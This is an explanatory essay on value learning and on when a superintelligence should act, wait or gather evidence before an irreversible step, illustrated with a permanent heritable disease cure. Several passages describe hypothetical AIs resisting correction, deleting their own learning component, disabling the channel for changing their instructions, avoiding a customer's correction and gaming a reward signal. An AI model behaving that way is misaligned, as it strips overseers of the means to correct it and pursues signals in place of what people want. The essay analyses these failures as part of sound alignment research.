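# How a Superintelligence Should Act Before It Has Finished Learning Human Values

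## What does it mean to act on values that are still being learned?

Value learning is a proposed method for giving an artificial intelligence its goals. Designers build the system to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, statements and corrections, and to act on what it infers, rather than giving it a fixed goal. Most writing on the method is about superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, because errors in its goals could be enormous and hard to repair.

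Inferring human values takes time, and a machine that has learned only part of what people value still has to choose what to do in the meantime. Doing nothing is one of the choices. Until the learning ends, if it ever does, the machine has only provisional values, which are its current best estimate of human values, or a range of estimates, that it remains open to revising.

Writing the goal by hand would avoid the delay, but hand-written goals go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a superintelligence told to find a process that rids a human body of cancer cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnapping people for experiments. Soares argued that adding prohibitions one by one does not help much, because the system keeps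 searching and takes the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. A machine clever enough to work out what its designers meant might still not act on it, just as people who know that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraception.

### A disease, a permanent cure and two kinds of AI

Suppose an AI could end a disease for good by making a heritable change to human biology that nobody could reverse once it had spread. The AI is as sure of the biology as anyone could be, but it does not know whether people would endorse the change on reflection, meaning after learning the relevant facts and thinking hard about them. Patients might welcome it. Others might object that it alters all later generations without their consent, and it is not obvious which view people would hold after a long discussion.

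This uncertainty is more or less pressing depending partly on who decides when the AI acts. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then pauses for the next one, from a "sovereign", which has an "open-ended mandate" to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A genie would work on the disease only because somebody told it to, and it would stop afterwards. A sovereign would decide for itself whether the disease called for action, and people would have no scheduled pause in which to object.

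Genies and sovereigns differ less than their names suggest. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, records his point that either type could offer a preview of what it is about to do, and that each could more or less imitate the other. The guide adds that even an AI that held an ordinary office job and ran its own affairs would count as a sovereign. A genie also faces the problem of unknown values. Soares's cancer machine is following an order, but it still needs to know a great deal about what people care about to follow it safely. The sovereign is the harder case, though, because it has to decide for itself when it knows enough.

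### Dewey's agent

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, provides the terms needed to state the problem exactly. A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, such as an entire future course of events. A reward function scores single steps, and the agent tries to collect a high total. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. When the agent does not know which outcome will follow an action, it can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

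The probabilities change as evidence comes in. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives an early example involving values. A machine is considering an action X and does not know whether X is "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, so the prior probability, the one the machine holds before hearing anything, is 90%. In 72,000 of those 90,000 worlds the programmer says that X is Friendly, in 17,991 the programmer says nothing, and in 9 the programmer wrongly calls it unFriendly. The machine then reads the message "X is unFriendly". Even if the programmer would call X unFriendly in only half of the 10,000 worlds where it is not Friendly, the posterior probability that X is Friendly, the one the machine holds after reading the message, is less than 0.2%.

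Daniel Dewey turned this kind of updating into a general design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Dewey argued that such an agent pursues the reward rather than what people want. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading guide, illustrates the difference between the two designs with an owner who says "friendly" whenever the AI does something good. A reinforcement learner might do whatever makes the owner say the word most often, including using tricks. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else that it values, so it gains nothing from tricks, which make the word less reliable evidence.

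Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions in place of one, and a rule that gives each of them a probability in the light of what the agent has seen and done. In lightly simplified notation, it chooses the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\;\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *a* is an action available now, *h* is a complete history of everything the agent might go on to observe and do up to some final date, and *U* is one of the utility functions in the pool. For each history that could follow an action, the agent scores the history by every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is the right one given the evidence in that history, and adds up the weighted scores. It then weights each history's total by how likely that history is if it takes the action, and adds up the results. The agent takes the action with the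 highest sum.

The agent evaluates each history using the weights it would give the candidate values at the end of that history, after seeing the evidence in it, rather than the weights it gives them today. Some invented numbers for the disease example show why this matters. Suppose the permanent change is worth 100 points if people would endorse it on reflection and −300 if they would not, leaving things alone is worth 0, and the AI puts the chance of endorsement at 80%. Acting now has an expected utility of 80 − 60 = 20, which beats doing nothing. Now suppose the AI could first spend a year on a study that would settle the question but reduce the final score by 10 points. There is an 80% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the AI makes the change and ends with 90 points, and a 20% chance that it is no, in which case the AI refrains and ends with −10. The expected utility is 72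 − 2 = 70, so the AI studies first.

If the AI could learn nothing from the study, though, it would make the change today, with a one-in-five chance of doing a permanent wrong. Uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful. When no more evidence is coming, the weighted average of the candidate utility functions is itself a fixed utility function, and the agent maximises it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the discussion under michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023) that replacing a known reward function with a distribution over several makes a difference only while the agent can still learn which is right.

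The formula also has no special penalty for permanence. An irreversible act scores badly only because the agent foresees histories in which it learns that the act was a mistake and can do nothing about it. If the biological change had been easy to reverse, the AI could have started at once, studied in the meantime, and undone the change if the objectors turned out to be right.

The design also leaves designers with the large tasks of supplying the pool and defining what counts as evidence about the values in it. Readers in the guide's discussion doubted that anyone could produce a pool that contained an adequate utility function. This doubt is serious because a candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

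### From uncertain goals to early action

Yudkowsky proposed this idea in 2001, a decade before the formula. He suggested that an AI's top-level goals should be hypotheses about what is good, which could be wrong because the truth lies outside the machine. He warned that merely calling a goal's strength a "probability" achieves little. If some event or signal simply turns that strength up or down, the AI's real goal will probably turn out to be that signal.

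He also saw that openness to correction is not enough, and illustrated this with a series of short comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the crudest version, it refuses to be corrected because a new goal would mean fewer copies. In a later and better design, it accepts the correction gladly, but it has already transformed the Midwest. Only the last version checks before acting, because it reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if it has understood the instruction, while acting at once would destroy the Midwest if it has not.

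Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that such an AI aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The paper also gave rules for the period before that target is clear. If a young AI finds people's wishes too inconsistent or unpredictable to work out, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. It should also need much stronger evidence for a "do this" than for a "don't". In the disease case, this rule would count heavily against the permanent change.

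Bostrom brought value learning to a wider readership in 2014. He described an AI whose final goal is to realise the values written down in a sealed envelope. The AI cannot read the contents, but it can guess at them from people's other writing and general behaviour, and give each guess a probability. Its goal stays the same as it revises its view of what the goal requires.

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) considers learning a utility function so good that an AI maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Much of the discussion of this project assumes unlimited computing power and data, and Shah lists practical problems that this assumption hides. One is using the learned function to choose actions "before it has converged", meaning before it has settled enough that further evidence would hardly change it. Another is that a function learned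 in familiar conditions may become invalid in new ones. An AI that permanently changed human biology early on would face both problems, because it would be taking a large action before the function had converged and creating conditions that nobody has lived in.

### Act, wait, ask or take a smaller step

In Yudkowsky's last dialogue, the delay lasts ten seconds. In the disease case, people die while the AI decides, so the right choice is no longer obvious. If the AI acts at once, it saves the most patients but risks harming everyone's descendants if its current estimate of human values is wrong. If it waits, the disease continues, and waiting helps only if the AI learns in the meantime. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions, but it doesn't settle how long a pause is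 justified when people die during it.

The AI could ask people what they value, but they may not have thought the question through, and the AI needs to know what they would say if they had. It is also unclear who should answer for people not yet born.

The superintelligence could instead take a smaller step, such as offering a treatment that wears off after a month. This would help some patients, and their reactions would provide evidence that it would not get by waiting. But a smaller step may still be irreversible. For example, a trial of the permanent change on a thousand volunteers could not be undone for them or their children.

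Dewey's formula can rank all of these options, since each is an action *a*. But the ranking is only as reliable as the numbers put into it. With the scores above, lowering the probability of endorsement from 80% to 70% changes the expected result of acting now from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 20.

### Losing the way back, and losing the means of correction

An action is irreversible in the ordinary sense when the world can no longer get back to its earlier state, or to one as good. The biological change is irreversible in this sense, but it need not damage the AI's ability to learn. People could tell the AI afterwards that it had made a terrible mistake, and it could learn from this and never do anything similar again.

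Other actions leave the rest of the world unchanged but remove the means of correcting the AI. Soares described a hypothetical system that has learned its values badly and gives high ratings to futures full of cheap mechanical dolls that imitate happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer dolls. It also knows that it can delete the part of itself that learns from the data, and its current ratings favor doing so. The deletion does no immediate harm and creates no dolls right away, but it makes the error permanent.

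Yudkowsky had set out the same logic as simple arithmetic. An AI with three goals that it regards as correct by definition considers whether to let its programmers remove one. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it doesn't. Pursuing all three is better by its current goals, so it stops them. An AI that treats its goals as hypotheses has a reason to judge differently, because the programmers' wish to remove a goal is evidence that the goal was wrong.

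In the disease case, the AI might cautiously offer only the treatment that wears off, but also disable the channel through which people could change its instructions, to keep a nervous official from interrupting the programme. Disabling the channel may be a worse mistake than making a wrong permanent change to patients' bodies. However large, that change would be one error, but without the channel people couldn't correct any of the AI's later errors. The loss of the channel is also easier to miss, because nothing visible has happened.

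*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that a robot unsure of its objective can have a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person's decision to press it gives the robot information about that objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't extend to an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference that teaches it nothing. Such an agent has reason to see the human override as a disadvantage. The incentive to defer also weakens if the agent grows overconfident or the people correcting it behave irrationally. Overconfidence is a particular danger for a value learner, because its task is to become less uncertain, and it could become sure of the wrong values while people still needed to correct it.

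## Can learning what people value ever be finished?

An AI's estimate of human values could stay unfinished for several reasons. The AI may have seen too little of what people do and say. Several sets of values may fit all the available evidence equally well. Or people's values may be changing or not yet formed, so there is no settled answer to find. More observation reliably helps only with the first problem.

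Too little data is also the easiest case in theory. Much of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In the usual setting there are finitely many states, each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that an observer can estimate a person's policy in this setting by dividing the number of times the person takes an action in a state by the number of visits to that state. If the person keeps returning to every state, these fractions converge to the true policy. Theorists therefore tend to assume that the observer already knows the policy completely, and ask which reward functions are consistent with it, of which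 there is always more than one.

### What unlimited data leave open

Amin and Singh (2016) illustrate the problem with a maze in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent always takes a shortest route to a square called x. It may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move, so watching the agent longer in the same maze would not show which is correct. The reward functions that fit the data make up the feasible set, and values are only partially identifiable when several reward functions fit all possible data equally well.

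Some members of the feasible set differ only in their units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so this ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity about y matters because it could affect what the agent does in a different maze.

A value learner of Dewey's kind cannot use evidence to decide between two candidate utility functions that predict the same evidence. Each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays where the designers set it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the problem, notes that the same is true of two scientific theories with identical predictions. This does no harm in science, because either theory will do for making predictions. But a value learner uses its candidates to choose actions, and candidates that agree about everything people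 have done may still recommend opposite actions next.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. One kind is demonstrations by a noisily rational person, who usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one:

$$P(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)$$

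Here *Q\**(*s*, *a*) is the highest total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Even if we know this policy completely, we can change the reward function in two ways without changing the behaviour.

The first change, potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and set

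$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the state the person leaves and *s′* the state they reach. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for one state and 0 for all others. The reward for arriving in that state rises by 9. The reward for leaving it falls by 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole course of events everything cancels except a term for the starting state, which no action can affect. An observer therefore can't tell whether a person enjoys being in that state or just puts up with it for the sake of what follows.

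The other change redistributes reward among the states an action might lead to next, while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance. Rewards of 2 for X and 2 for Y average 2, and so do rewards of 4 and 0, or 0 and 4. The person can only take the gamble or refuse it, so all three reward functions predict the same behaviour.

Asking people to compare courses of events leaves less of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a noisily rational person compares pieces of any length, down to single steps, the answers determine the reward for every step that is possible in that environment. Comparing only complete courses of events, each from a possible starting state, cannot rule out some potential shaping or determine the reward for steps that nobody can reach. Either kind of comparison would settle whether X is better than Y.

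Comparisons are so informative partly because people make mistakes. People who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of their preferences. For example, they might always rank a permanent cure above a temporary treatment, and the treatment above nothing. An observer still wouldn't know whether they consider the treatment almost as good as the cure or barely better than nothing, which matters if the AI must choose between a safe treatment and a risky cure. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their error rate shows how far apart the options are. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula.

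### Why new powers make harmless ambiguity harmful

Now suppose the AI gains the ability to choose between X and Y directly. If the rewards for X and Y are 2 and 2, it doesn't matter which it picks. If they are 4 and 0, it should always pick X, and if they are 0 and 4, it should always pick Y. Before gaining this ability, an AI that had learned any of these reward functions would have served the person equally well.

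The disease example has the same structure. Parents have always passed on a mixture of genes that they did not choose. Their decisions to have children may show how they value the whole gamble, but not which heritable traits they would pick if they could. The theorems about comparisons do not apply here either, because they cover only steps that are already possible. The AI could describe the permanent cure and ask people about it, but their answers would be guesses about something nobody has lived with.

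Even a slight change in what actions do can make two reward functions that agreed before favour different actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent trying to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give 0 for a straight move up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, and trying to go left earns −1. On a dry floor, where the agent goes exactly where it aims, going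 right earns more than going left under the first function and less under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the effects of actions differ in even one state between the environment where the AI learned and the one where it acts, the feasible set contains reward functions that are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the potential shaping example, the changes of +9 and −10 cancel out when γ is 0.9, but raising γ to 0.99 gives them a net effect of −0.9. Multiplying Φ by a thousand increases that effect to −900.

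These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that an AI would usually learn a bad reward function. The result about the effects of actions also assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action actually leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, they can't be redistributed among the action's possible outcomes. Still, people often care about outcomes rather than the acts that produce them, and a superintelligence would be valuable largely because it could bring about outcomes that people can't. The AI could choose the action with the least bad worst case across the feasible set, but it still wouldn't know which reward function in the set was right.

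### How far the feasible set can shrink

Many of these ambiguities don't matter for a given task. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse and Abate show that this condition holds for a noisily rational person in the environment where the AI learned, provided the AI has the right model of how the person chooses. All the reward functions that fit the data then rank every policy in the same order there. An AI that does familiar work by familiar means could therefore finish learning the values it needs for that work, even though it would never finish learning human values in general.

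Changing the environment can also shrink the set. In Amin and Singh's maze, an experimenter could move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the experimenter learns that y is rewarding and learns something about how its reward compares with x's.

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can choose where each action leads. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because one experiment can test many states at once.

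Their simulations show how inaccurate reward estimates from a single environment can be. On a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. In the best of 1,300 variants that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward still averaged more than 5.

Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting unknowns. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function that depends on state and action has *nk* unknown numbers. A policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so *n* remain free, one for each state. Observing a second agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor, or in a different enough environment, can supply the missing equations and fix the reward function up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping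 and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same result. Environments that are too similar also magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person in the same environment can actively help the machine resolve its uncertainty, ambiguity about what the person values remains as long as there is only one task, so the machine still needs a variety of tasks.

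A superintelligence would learn the most about people's values from environments that contain its new powers. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can arrange the agent's environment however it likes. In the disease case, the AI would also have to let people actually choose heritable traits to observe how they do it, and that is the irreversible step it was unsure about.

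### Mistaken models of how people choose

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn their values into choices. But people are forgetful, impatient and systematically biased, so any simple model of them will be partly wrong.

Skalse and Abate study how much error the standard models of human choice can tolerate. If the AI assumes that people always choose optimally, it can tolerate none. If it assumes that they are noisily rational, it can have the wrong value of β and still rank all policies correctly, but no other kind of error is safe. If the AI needs only the best policy, it is roughly enough that people take the best action more often than any other. But even this fails if the AI is slightly wrong about people's discount factor or about what their actions lead to. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can produce large errors in the inferred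 values, though their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, whom they consider unlikely to exist.

An AI could avoid assuming a wrong model by learning the model from behaviour as well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values.

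Take a patient who declines a treatment. At least three readings fit perfectly:

| Reading | What the patient values | How the patient chooses | What would serve those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Declining scores 1, accepting scores 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | Helping the patient decline |
| Anti-rational | Declining scores −1, accepting scores 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Getting the patient treated |
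| No goal | Everything scores 0 | Declines whatever the scores are | Anything at all |

Watching the patient in other environments doesn't help, because each reading can be extended to cover whatever the patient does there. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help either, even though most people would call the anti-rational reading far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Any correct explanation of the patient must contain enough information to generate the patient's policy. A few extra lines of code can then turn that policy into any of the readings in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

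Negating both the reward function and the planner in the explanation that people would accept as reasonable also produces the same behaviour, and adds almost nothing to the program's length. An AI that preferred simple explanations therefore could not distinguish a patient who wants to be well from one who wants to be ill and reliably fails to become ill.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it would have to include the exact size of every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

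People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Designers would have to give an AI some such assumptions. Assuming that people mostly try to get what they want would rule out the anti-rational patient, but the AI would still not know whether this particular patient is making a mistake, and it needs to know that before it tries to change the patient's mind.

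### Values that change or have not yet formed

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) describe a person whose preferences reverse over time. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, as people often seem to, so a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. Before the person buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. After they buy it, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

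The person might stick to the original plan, or buy the membership and never use it, or foresee this and not buy it. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited data on such a person's behaviour generally leaves the reward function too ambiguous to work out what someone who discounts differently should do. But even if an AI knew all the rewards exactly, they wouldn't determine whether it should side with the person who bought the membership or the one who now wants to go home.

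In this example the rewards stay fixed and only their weights shift, but sometimes the values themselves seem unsettled. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, people said which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, heard an argument for one of the answers, and sometimes changed their minds. An AI that learned from such answers would be learning partly about how someone had asked the question.

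If people have not yet formed a view on a permanent change to human heredity, a superintelligence could not find one in records of their past choices, even with a better model of their biases. The view they form after thinking about it might depend on who takes part in the discussion and which arguments come first.

In the earlier calculation, a year of study was worth the delay because it would settle whether people endorsed the cure. If the AI instead spent the year collecting more records of how people behaved before the cure existed, it could end with the same 80% it started with.

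## When is it worth waiting to learn more before acting?

Waiting to learn is useful only if the agent might learn something that changes its decision. Statisticians and economists have worked out how much such learning is worth, mostly for agents that are unsure of facts such as the return on an investment. Their results also apply to a value learner like Dewey's, which treats what people want as another unknown fact.

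In a version of the disease case with smaller numbers, the permanent change is worth 10 points if people would endorse it on reflection and −20 if they would not, and leaving things alone is worth 0. The AI puts the chance of endorsement at 80%, so acting now has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4. If the AI could first find out for certain, it would act only when the answer was yes, and its expected utility would be 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting for the answer is therefore worth up to 4 points, before subtracting any losses from waiting, because it lets the AI avoid a 20% chance of losing 20 points.

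Real evidence is rarely certain. Suppose the AI can hold a consultation that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The AI acts if it hears yes, which is correct with probability 0.72 and mistaken with probability 0.02, for an expected 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8 points. If it hears no, its estimate of the chance of endorsement drops to 31%, and it doesn't act. This consultation is worth up to 2.8 points.

A consultation that is right 60% of the time has no value, because the AI would make the change whatever answer it got. Even after hearing no, it would put the chance of endorsement at 73%, and acting is the better choice whenever that chance is above two-thirds.

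### Good's theorem

In none of these cases does the AI expect to do worse by listening first. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true of free information in general. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retraces the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In the notation used for Dewey's agent, the theorem is

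$$\sum_{e}P(e)\,\max_{a}\,E[U(a)\mid e]\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{a}\,\sum_{e}P(e)\,E[U(a)\mid e]$$

where *e* is a possible piece of evidence and *E*[*U*(*a*) | *e*] is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has seen *e*. On the left, the agent looks at the evidence and then picks the best action for what it has seen. On the right, it picks one action now and keeps to it whatever the evidence would have been.

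The inequality holds because the agent can still choose, after looking, whatever action it would choose now, so for each possible *e* it does at least as well as before. The average of the best results is therefore at least as high as the best average result. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the agent sees, as with the 60% consultation.

The theorem is about what the agent can expect before it sees the evidence, but the evidence may still mislead it. With the 90% consultation, for example, there are 2% of cases in which people would object but the AI hears yes.

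Good's proof also depends on several conditions, which Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*, including that looking must not itself make the agent worse off and must leave the options as they were. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be lit when it is needed. Testing the permanent change on volunteers partly violates this condition, because the volunteers can no longer benefit from the answer.

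The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action, and it must be free to disregard what it hears. If it had to obey the 60% consultation, it would expect only 3.2 points, less than the 4 it gets by acting at once. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, therefore distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from one.

Some exceptions are less obvious. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who learns the villain's name before choosing a book and so can no longer enjoy the crime novel. In another of its cases, a psychologist correctly predicts which of two boxes a person would pick without any information, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who saw this offers the person a note naming the box, but such notes are right only 90% of the time. A person who reads the note will follow it and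 get 90 cents on average, while a person who doesn't read it will get the full dollar. The proof fails here because the dollar's location depends on which box the person would pick without the note.

### What a permanent act gives up

The AI gains by waiting for an answer only because the biological change is permanent. If an AI takes a permanent action, it can't reverse it in light of what it learns later.

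The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked this out independently while studying land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

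*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version of the model. In each of two periods, a planner can develop a piece of land or preserve it, and learns the second-period benefits of each option only when that period begins. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. Fisher remarks that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have ignored the coming information, though doing so may seem irrational.

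In the disease case, suppose that making the change now instead of next year adds *b* points because patients recover sooner. Acting now is then worth 4 + *b* points on average. If the AI will learn the answer during the year, waiting is worth 8, so acting now is better only if *b* is more than 4. An analyst who uses averages would value waiting at only 4, the average result of making the same change a year later, and would therefore act now if *b* were even slightly above zero.

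The analyst has left out the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that an agent can still use because it has put off an irreversible act:

$$\text{quasi-option value}=E\big[\max(B_{\text{act}},B_{\text{refrain}})\big]-\max\big(E[B_{\text{act}}],\,E[B_{\text{refrain}}]\big)$$

Here the *B*s are the later benefits of acting and of refraining. In the example the quasi-option value is 8 − 4 = 4. It can never be negative, for the same reason that free information can't lower expected utility in Good's theorem, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher explains that the "quasi" originally distinguished it from an older notion of option value, which does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

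A positive quasi-option value doesn't show that the AI should wait. The quasi-option value is 4 whether *b* is 3 or 5, but waiting is better by only 1 point when *b* is 3, and the AI should go ahead when *b* is 5. Fisher treated quasi-option value as equivalent to the option value used in the theory of business investment, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) separates the two. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth if the AI preserves the land, while the investment version measures the net value of preserving it when learning is possible. The decision also depends on what is lost by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) makes this point for business investment, where a firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

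Delay is justified only if the AI has an opportunity to learn more. The OECD, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, lists this as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and permanence. If the AI will still put the chance of endorsement at 80% next year, the quasi-option value is zero and waiting only loses *b*.

Dewey's formula already accounts for what the agent may learn later, so adding the quasi-option value would count the same benefit twice.

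### Refining one's own values and learning someone else's

Good's theorem applies to an agent that learns about the world while its values stay fixed. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for agents that become clearer about their own values. They model reflection as splitting one option into several that the agent had not told apart. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange and assume that whatever one gains the other loses. On reflection, the arborist finds that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind. "Sharing the orange" turns out to include giving her the seeds and him the rind, which suits them both, as well as the reverse, which suits neither.

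A single agent gains from learning more because it can then choose the best version of an option instead of accepting the average. Suppose an agent values "introduce the cure" at 4 points without having considered how to do it. On reflection, it sees that it could make the change in everyone at once or let each family decide, and that it had been treating these as equally likely. It may find that one is worth 7 points to it and the other 1. The average is still 4, but the agent can now choose the version worth 7 points.

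London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from reflecting is always above zero if three conditions hold. The agent's current valuation of an option must equal the average valuation it expects to have after reflecting. The agent must be uncertain how the finer options will compare. And reflection must not use up anything the agent values. They also consider the case where each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero. The agent should then continue as long as it expects the next round to gain more than it uses up. If successive rounds would gain 4, 2 and 1 points and each uses up 1.5, the agent should stop after two.

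This theorem measures the gain by the agent's own values, so it does not cover an AI that is learning what other people value. Soares's hypothetical system, which gave high ratings to futures full of mechanical dolls, could reflect on which dolls it liked best. It would expect to benefit by its own standard, but people would be no better off.

Good's result is the relevant one for an AI that serves other people's values, but whether it applies depends on how the designers define the AI's goal. An essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes a delivery robot that is 60% sure a customer wants a parcel taken home and 40% sure the customer wants it taken to the office. One route passes the restaurant where the customer is having lunch, and the customer could correct the robot there.

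Suppose the robot maximises its current best guess, which gives 1 point for delivery to the home and 0 for the office. If it avoids the customer, it expects 1 point. If it meets the customer, there is a 40% chance that it will change its mind and go to the office, so by its current guess it expects only 0.6. It would be willing to lose up to 0.4 points on a detour to avoid the correction. Now suppose the designers define its goal as Dewey does, by what all the evidence will indicate in the end, including evidence still to come. With the same uncertainty about the customer, the robot now expects 0.6 points if it avoids the customer and 1 if the two meet, so it has a reason to learn and would give up as much as 0.4 points to be corrected.

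London and Mohseni's theorem does apply to the people whose values the AI is trying to learn. If the AI waits, they have time to think about whether they want a permanent change to human heredity, and they can expect to benefit from that time by their own standards. But they must be able to trust the process. If they foresee that a one-sided campaign would win them over, the view they expect to hold later differs from their current one, and the theorem no longer applies.

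### When expecting to learn favours less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that an agent that expects to learn more should keep more in reserve when making some irreversible decisions, but not others.

When the choice is all or nothing, an agent that should wait when it expects poor information should also wait when it expects better information. Acting now leaves it nothing to decide later, so better information can make waiting more attractive but not acting now. Epstein also considered a planner who can pave any amount of farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Expecting to learn more never justifies paving more land at first, and it can justify paving less.

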